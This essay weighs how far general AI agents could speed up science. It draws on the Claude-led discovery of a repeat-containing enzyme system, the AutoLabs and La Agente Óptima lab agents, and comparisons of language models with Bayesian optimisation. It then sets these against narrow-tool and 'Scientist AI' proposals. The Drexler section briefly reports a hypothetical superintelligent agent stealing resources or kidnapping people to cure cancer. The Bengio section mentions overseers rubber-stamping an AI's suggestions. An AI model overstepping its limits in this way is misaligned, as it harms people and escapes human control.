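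People did all the laboratory experiments and found that the virus copies the repeats into separate pieces of RNA when it infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria. The repeats resemble those in CRISPR, and Feng Zhang, one of the inventors of CRISPR gene editing, called them "genuinely intriguing". Nobody yet knows what ART does. Dario Amodei told the UN Security Council that the finding was preliminary but might be a new way to edit genes.

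The history of CRISPR suggests how much work on ART may remain. Gene editing came 17 years after Francisco Mojica argued that CRISPR's repeats were important, and ART is at about the stage CRISPR had reached when he made that argument, with some extra data on its RNA. Better tools should make the remaining steps much faster, but each will need new experiments.

Researchers also dispute how much of ART was new. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* notes that a 2021 study of a giant virus called MarsHill had described the enzyme and a stretch of DNA beside it that codes for no protein. According to *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, Anthropic acknowledged that others had already identified the enzyme but said Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and the second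 gene as parts of one system.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen disputes that too. He told The New York Times that his team had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude while using it for research (republished in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations.

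The company's evidence on how the agent found the repeats comes from *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues say the session transcripts show Claude reading the DNA and recognising that the repeats were unusual. They also link this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This evidence makes it plausible that the agent spotted the pattern itself, but doesn't rule out that something it had learned earlier influenced the search. Independent researchers could test for such influence by giving the same task to a model whose training ended before the Copenhagen group first used Claude.

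Even if Claude worked entirely independently, the 21 hours and the four years aren't directly comparable, because the agents found a candidate worth testing, while the Copenhagen group had also been trying to understand it. The search shows that agents can examine far more DNA than people have time to read.

### Robots and novices at the bench

Explaining an experiment to the machine is sometimes the slow part. Before using a chemistry robot called Big Kahuna at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, in the United States, a scientist has to work out every step with an engineer. AZoM's *Open Source AutoLabs Tool Speeds Battery Science Innovation at PNNL* says this can take weeks. The laboratory built AutoLabs, a set of agents that turn a plain description of an experiment into instructions for the robot and check them for mistakes.

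AutoLabs could shorten those weeks of preparation considerably, but researchers tested it on only five experiments, which increased in difficulty. Its final version produced instructions that the robot's software accepted for the first four. It had occasional problems with the fifth. R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop* reports that the robot could fully carry out only two of the five. A person still reviews the instructions before the robot starts.

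Where there is no suitable robot, an agent has to work through people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomised trial of how much AI advice helps people with little laboratory experience. The trial assigned 153 novices to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone while attempting a series of standard biology tasks, including growing cells, in a real laboratory. Only 5.2% of those with AI completed all the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. That is about four people against five, so the difference could easily be chance.

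So few participants succeeded that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either. The models dated from mid-2025, and later ones may give better advice or detect mistakes from photographs of the work. Still, nearly everyone in both groups failed to complete the sequence despite having plenty of written information. They probably lacked some practical skills, such as keeping a culture free of contamination, which a novice learns by growing cells and waiting to see whether they survive.

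## What general agents add to narrow tools

A biologist in 2026 can already predict protein structures with AlphaFold, rank candidates with a statistical model and send her plates to a robot. Measuring what a general agent adds therefore means comparing it with a scientist who has these narrow tools and still runs the project herself.

A general agent has generality, meaning it can work on most parts of a project and in most fields. It also has agency, meaning it decides what to do next and does it without waiting for a person. A system can have one without much of the other. A chatbot that answers questions about any science but takes no action has generality but very little agency. A robotic laboratory that mixes, measures and adjusts a single recipe all night has some agency but almost no generality.

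### Where each saving comes from

| Source of speed | Needs generality? | Needs agency? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading existing evidence | Yes | Rarely | Linking fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome took papers from two fields but no laboratory |
| Choosing from a list of tests | No | No | A statistical program picked which of 224 battery-charging protocols to try |
| Deciding what belongs on the list | Yes | No | Chemists worked out which ingredients had spoiled nearly all of 384 reactions |
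| Running tests in parallel | No | No | Plates, barcodes and robots work equally well whoever plans the experiment |
| Shortening waits | Only to find the shortcut | No | Any laboratory can switch to a faster-growing bacterium once somebody suggests it |
| Joining the steps | Only when something unexpected happens | Yes | Somebody or something has to read each result and start the next round |
| Inventing instruments | Yes | To build and test them | A new microscope takes optics, chemistry, software and biology |

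The difference between choosing from a list and writing the list is important. A better optimiser would have shortened the 12 months that the biomedical project spent optimising the wrong thing, but it would not have corrected the mistake.

A general agent that works without supervision saves the largest share of time when experiments are quick. Suppose a person takes one day to look at each result and approve the next experiment. That day makes a one-hour round 25 times as long, a four-day yeast round 25% longer and a three-month mouse round about 1% longer. Even with quick experiments, a simple program that starts the next batch automatically can save much of that time, as long as nothing goes wrong.

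*La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for a better catalyst in which people spent 34.7 hours thinking about 160 experiments. A language-model agent needed about one hour, but it got through experiments only twice as fast because other limits on the laboratory offset most of the 35-fold gain in thinking speed.

### A 36-month project with tools and with an agent

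Hebenstreit and colleagues used the example of a three-year project with 24 months of thinking, nine months of laboratory work that machines can speed up, and three months of fixed waiting. They didn't compare agents with narrow tools, but their formula makes that comparison easy.

Suppose narrow tools speed up half the thinking 100 times and the laboratory work 25 times, while people do the other half of the thinking at their usual pace. In months, the project takes

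12 + 12 ÷ 100 + 9 ÷ 25 + 3 = 15.5

A general agent that speeds up all the thinking 100 times, with the same laboratory, takes

24 ÷ 100 + 9 ÷ 25 + 3 = 3.6

Now add three years of fixed waiting, roughly the time it takes to follow a group of mice until they have all died.

| | Three months of waiting | Three years and three months of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 36.0 months | 72.0 months |
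| People with narrow tools | 15.5 months | 51.5 months |
| General agent | 3.6 months | 39.6 months |
| Agent's advantage over narrow tools | 4.3 times | 1.3 times |

These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured how much of the thinking in a typical project narrow tools could take over. For the shorter project, the agent is 6.9 times faster if the tools cover a tenth of the thinking and 1.7 times faster if they cover nine tenths. The share hardly matters for the longer project, where the agent is 1.1 to 1.5 times faster over the same range.

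The agent saves almost 12 months in both columns of the table. Saving a year matters if the result is a cure, even on a project that would otherwise take more than four years. The savings also add up when each project builds on the last. In ten years, people with narrow tools could finish seven of the shorter projects one after another, while an agent could finish 33. Of the longer projects, people could finish two and an agent three.

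The calculation assumes that the agent and the people run the same experiments. The agent's advantage would be larger if it chose better experiments, and several groups have tested whether language models choose better experiments than people.

### Language models against optimisers

The usual narrow tool for choosing experiments is Bayesian optimisation, the method behind the battery search. It starts with no information about batteries or genes except what people put into its statistical model. A language model is trained on a large part of the scientific literature, so its first guesses ought to be better.

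*LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (Gupta, Hartford and Liu, 2025) compared the two approaches on data from real experiments in which biologists had switched off more than 18,000 human genes one at a time. In each data set, 654 to 943 genes strongly affected some trait, such as how much of an immune signal the cell makes. Each method chose 128 genes per round for five rounds and received the results of each round before choosing again. Its score was the number of genes with strong effects that it found.

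They also ran the language models with shuffled results, so that each gene was paired with another gene's outcome. A model that learns from its experiments should do much worse with these results. This table gives the scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. The column for classical methods shows the best of three results on each data set, which slightly overstates their performance. The last column is an estimate of what 640 random picks would find.

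| Data set | Claude, true results | Claude, shuffled results | Best classical method | Random picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | 59 | 58 | 148 | 23 |
| IFNG | 79 | 79 | 74 | 33 |
| Carnevale | 44 | 42 | 38 | 33 |
| Sanchez | 32 | 34 | 39 | 33 |
| Sanchez Down | 52 | 58 | 42 | 33 |

Shuffling the results made almost no difference to Claude's performance. On the first two data sets it found about two and a half times as many genes as random picking would, so it must have already known something useful about genes. On the Sanchez data it did no better than chance. An agent that doesn't learn from its results gains nothing from working in rounds, so Claude could have named all 640 genes at the start and tested them together in a fifth of the time.

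In tests by Gupta and colleagues, classical methods beat small open models in most comparisons, but Claude beat the best classical method on three of the five data sets. Their conclusion that classical methods consistently beat language-model agents is therefore too broad. They have stronger evidence that the models ignored feedback than that the models chose badly.

Prior knowledge helps less when a problem resembles nothing in the literature. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Adaptive Acquisition in Bayesian Optimization* (2026) tested whether an open model, Llama 3.3, could find the lowest point of a standard mathematical test function shaped like a long curved valley. The model had 30 attempts, and the prompt contained no clue about the function's shape. The model's guesses jumped around and improved more slowly than those of the usual Bayesian methods, which followed the valley smoothly.

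The pattern seems to be similar in real laboratories. Möller and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that language models do well at improving chemical reactions that resemble well-documented ones, while Bayesian optimisation is often better for little-studied chemistry. In the catalyst search, which had 25 quantities to adjust, the language model kept to a narrow group of recipes and made reasoning errors that only a human check revealed. A team of experts who were also given 160 experiments tried more varied recipes. The agent worked faster, but the experts' best catalyst was more active on average than those from two separate runs of the agent.

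These findings may be out of date for the best current models. GPT-5's recipes for making protein got cheaper over six rounds at Ginkgo, which suggests that it learned something from the results, but people also kept improving the materials and information it was given. Repeating the shuffled-results test with a newer model would cost very little where the data already exist.

Researchers have mostly responded by combining the two. Gupta and colleagues had a language model name a handful of promising genes, then used a simple program to add the most similar untested ones. This did about as well as the classical methods or better. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026), which describes a self-driving laboratory, also treats the failure to use feedback as a serious problem and does not try to solve it by relying more on the language model. In *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented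 Autoresearch* (2026), an agent runs the search but leaves the statistics to a Bayesian program, which it can reconfigure during the search. Möller and colleagues report that this combination did better on reaction benchmarks than either part alone, though none of those tests involved a real laboratory.

Möller and colleagues connected such an agent to real machines. Their system, La Agente Óptima, writes a program that runs the Bayesian search, then steps in only when something needs interpreting. In one test, the goal was to find a mixture of liquids whose droplets met a surface at an angle of 65 degrees. Partway through, the agent noticed that the measurements had gone wrong and fixed the problem. The search brought the angle from 71.4 down to 67.8 degrees. The agent then concluded that the available ingredients probably couldn't reach the target and recommended changing them, whereas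 an optimiser on its own would have kept searching the same ingredients.

In another test, the system raised the yield of a chemical reaction from 30% to 59% in 23 experiments over five days. It cost less and used much less starting material than a search directed by people. A person who checked the results once a day would have needed more than three weeks if each experiment depended on the one before. The developers ran these few tests themselves. The results suggest that general agents are most useful for setting up a search and noticing when it has gone wrong, and that a narrow tool can still choose most of the experiments in between.

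### Virtual biologists, services and tools

Amodei expects much more from agents than this. He expects the real acceleration to come from speeding up the whole research process, and says the most common misconception about his forecast is that he means AI as a tool for analysing data. Many biologists say such a tool can't produce more data or improve bad data, and he doesn't really dispute it. His virtual biologist would get around this limit by running its own experiments and inventing new methods of measurement.

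Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on molecular nanotechnology, thinks people can automate research without building a general agent. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of AI systems that each do a limited task. Some of these services would develop new ones, so the collection could eventually do everything a general agent can.

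Drexler uses medical research as a test case. Other writers had worried that a superintelligent agent told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler answers that nobody needs to give the whole job to one system. Separate systems could develop techniques, run experiments and model cells. People, advised by AI, would decide what to fund and would oversee tests on animals and patients, as the law already requires. He sees "no clear technical advantages to pursuing an AGI-agent approach" to this kind of research.

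Drexler says that the "comprehensive" in his proposal amounts to the same thing as the "general" in artificial general intelligence, so he is not arguing that narrow tools are enough. He spreads the generality over many systems and leaves the main decisions to people. In his later review, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he judges that this picture still fits AI development quite well, although language models turned out very different from anything he had anticipated. Products such as Claude Science, in which a coordinating agent hands tasks to specialists, look a lot like his services from the outside, but the coordinator and the specialists may all be the same general model.

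Drexler also argues that human oversight need not slow research. People cause delays when they take part in each step, but they can set goals and watch for danger without doing so. He makes this argument only for basic AI research and explicitly sets aside applications in the outside world. In a laboratory, how much human participation slows research depends on how long each round of experiments lasts. A one-day approval adds almost nothing to the length of a mouse study or a clinical trial, where people also have the best reasons to require approval. Approvals that sit in a queue for months can delay even these experiments substantially.

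Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that AI becomes very dangerous when it combines high intelligence, generality and autonomy. He defines artificial general intelligence by this combination, and he wants governments to stop developers from building such agents until the developers can guarantee the agents' security. AlphaFold predicts protein structures well but falls outside the definition because it has neither generality nor autonomy. Aguirre thinks that "Tool AI" of this sort could bring extraordinary benefits.

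In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed a system between narrow tools and general agents. Their "Scientist AI" would develop theories to explain data and answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. It would have no goals of its own and take no actions. A biologist could ask it which experiment she would learn the most from, but she would have to decide whether to run that experiment.

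The 36-month project gives a rough idea of how much slower such a system would be than the agent. Suppose it also speeds up all the thinking 100 times, but a person has to approve each of ten rounds. The project would take 3.9 months if each approval took a day and 5.9 months if each took a week, compared with 3.6 months for the agent and 15.5 months with narrow tools. If the project included three more years of waiting, week-long approvals would lengthen it by only 6%. In this example, nearly all of the agent's advantage comes from its generality rather than its agency.

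One objection is that research involves far more than ten decisions. Somebody has to fix the code, reorder the enzyme and work out why the third plate is cloudy. A thousand such decisions at ten minutes each would take a person about a month of work, which would slow the short project considerably. People might also get tired of checking and approve whatever the system suggests. The system and its users would then behave much like an agent, with most of the risks that Bengio and his colleagues wanted to avoid.

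### Building instruments that remove the wait

The calculations so far assume that waiting time is fixed, but Amodei and others expect general agents to invent instruments and methods that eliminate it. If they are right, the agent's advantage could be far larger than 1.3 times even for slow research, because the agent would no longer run the slow experiments.

*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, accepts that very fast thinkers would still have to wait for results. But it argues that if they thought 10,000 times as fast as people, they would soon see that waiting was their main problem and work to reduce it. They might design one bacterium that makes all the drugs they want to test, so that they need only one laboratory order. Or they might design a bacterium that responds to radio signals, so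 that they don't depend on slow human hands.

Both inventions would mostly save ordering and handling time. They might save a lot of it, since incubation took less than 3% of the half year GPT-5's protein project lasted. They would not make a tumour shrink faster in a patient taking one of the drugs.

The supplement's historical example is the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA. Its planners expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. According to the supplement, it finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and improved methods and equipment let researchers map most of the genome in the final two years.

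The dates are slightly off. The project ended in April 2003, but most of the sequencing took place in 1999 and 2000. Its laboratories took about four years to read their first billion letters, finishing in November 1999, and about four months to read the second billion. They announced a rough draft in June 2000 and spent most of the remaining time filling gaps and correcting errors. New machines that separated DNA in thin glass tubes instead of slabs of gel were an important reason for the speedup. More money and a race with a private company, Celera, also helped.

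The main step became twelve times faster, but the project took only two years less than the 15 planned. That comparison understates what the new machines achieved, because the planners had counted on better technology from the start. Even so, a speed-up in one step can't be assumed to speed up the whole project by the same factor.

Sequencing also suited this kind of improvement unusually well. Laboratories can read the pieces of a genome in almost any order, so they can work side by side, and the DNA doesn't have to grow or age in the meantime. Reading was slow because the machines were slow. Later machines processed more DNA in a given time and delivered results sooner, and by 2022 a Stanford-led team had reported reading a patient's genome in just over five hours. About 8% of the human genome remained unread until that year, when researchers finished it with instruments that could read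 much longer stretches of DNA at once.

The genome project is therefore good evidence that inventors can remove delays caused by the instrument, and better inventors could probably have removed them years earlier. It is weak evidence about delays caused by the thing under study. A better instrument can measure what is already in the blood of a healthy 60-year-old, but not a heart attack that she will have at 70. It may find an early sign of the heart attack, but somebody still has to learn how reliable the sign is.

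Inventing an instrument takes time too. Suppose an agent needs a year to build one that cuts each round of experiments from three months to one. A three-round project would then take 15 months instead of nine, but a ten-round project would take 22 months instead of 30. Building the instrument becomes much more worthwhile once other laboratories can use it, which is why Amodei emphasizes tools so much. Human scientists with narrow tools would also benefit from an instrument that an agent had invented, just as they benefit from AlphaFold.

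### Estimating one technology at a time

The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra has written that a large population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop "near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology" within a year or two. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) splits this claim into two parts. The first is that AI systems might quickly leave human experts far behind once they automate AI research, which Epoch's researchers find quite plausible. The second is that enough brilliant workers can build almost anything in a couple of years. The researchers don't claim to have refuted the second part, but they point out that hardly anyone has checked it, although some technologies must be much harder to develop than others.

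They propose a procedure for checking:

1. Pick one technology and define it exactly.
2. State some assumptions about the AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machines they control.
3. Estimate how long those workers would need, or what resources.

Epoch AI knows of only one public example with explicit assumptions about AI. Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and found that its capacity could double in weeks.

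Epoch argues that we don't need to model a superintelligence, which some say is impossible, because we can start with a billion AI workers that only match top human experts. If those workers could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, smarter ones could too. Otherwise, the debate could turn to what smarter ones would have to do differently.

Epoch also argues that engineers have sometimes seen far ahead. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket got to space. Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years early. But these examples show only that a good engineer can work out what is possible. Nobody could have calculated the 41-year delay from Tsiolkovsky's equation, and Cotra's claim is about the length of such delays. Epoch grants that its examples are hand-picked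 and that this kind of work is better at finding a plausible route than a date. Predicting the date also requires estimating how many rounds of testing the route needs and how long each round lasts.

The procedure works for medicine as well as for spacecraft. Amodei guesses that the most important thing for doubling the human lifespan might be a biological measure of ageing that stays reliable even when researchers design treatments to improve scores on it. The technology could be a blood test that shows within a year whether a treatment will make people live longer. The AI could be an unlimited number of general agents with fast robots and all the stored blood samples in the world.

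The agents could propose thousands of tests in the first week and use the stored samples to discard most of them. For new kinds of treatment, they would still have to compare the remaining tests with actual lifespans, which takes about three years in mice.

In people, the time depends mainly on how soon a treatment starts to prevent deaths. About 2% of people aged around 70 die each year. If a drug immediately halved their risk, a trial of 10,000 of them could detect the effect within about six months, because an effect that large takes only 65 deaths to detect. If the drug took five years to begin working, the trial would take more than five years, and so would the check on the blood test. More capable agents might find a drug that acts sooner, but they would still have to give it to people and wait to learn how soon it works.
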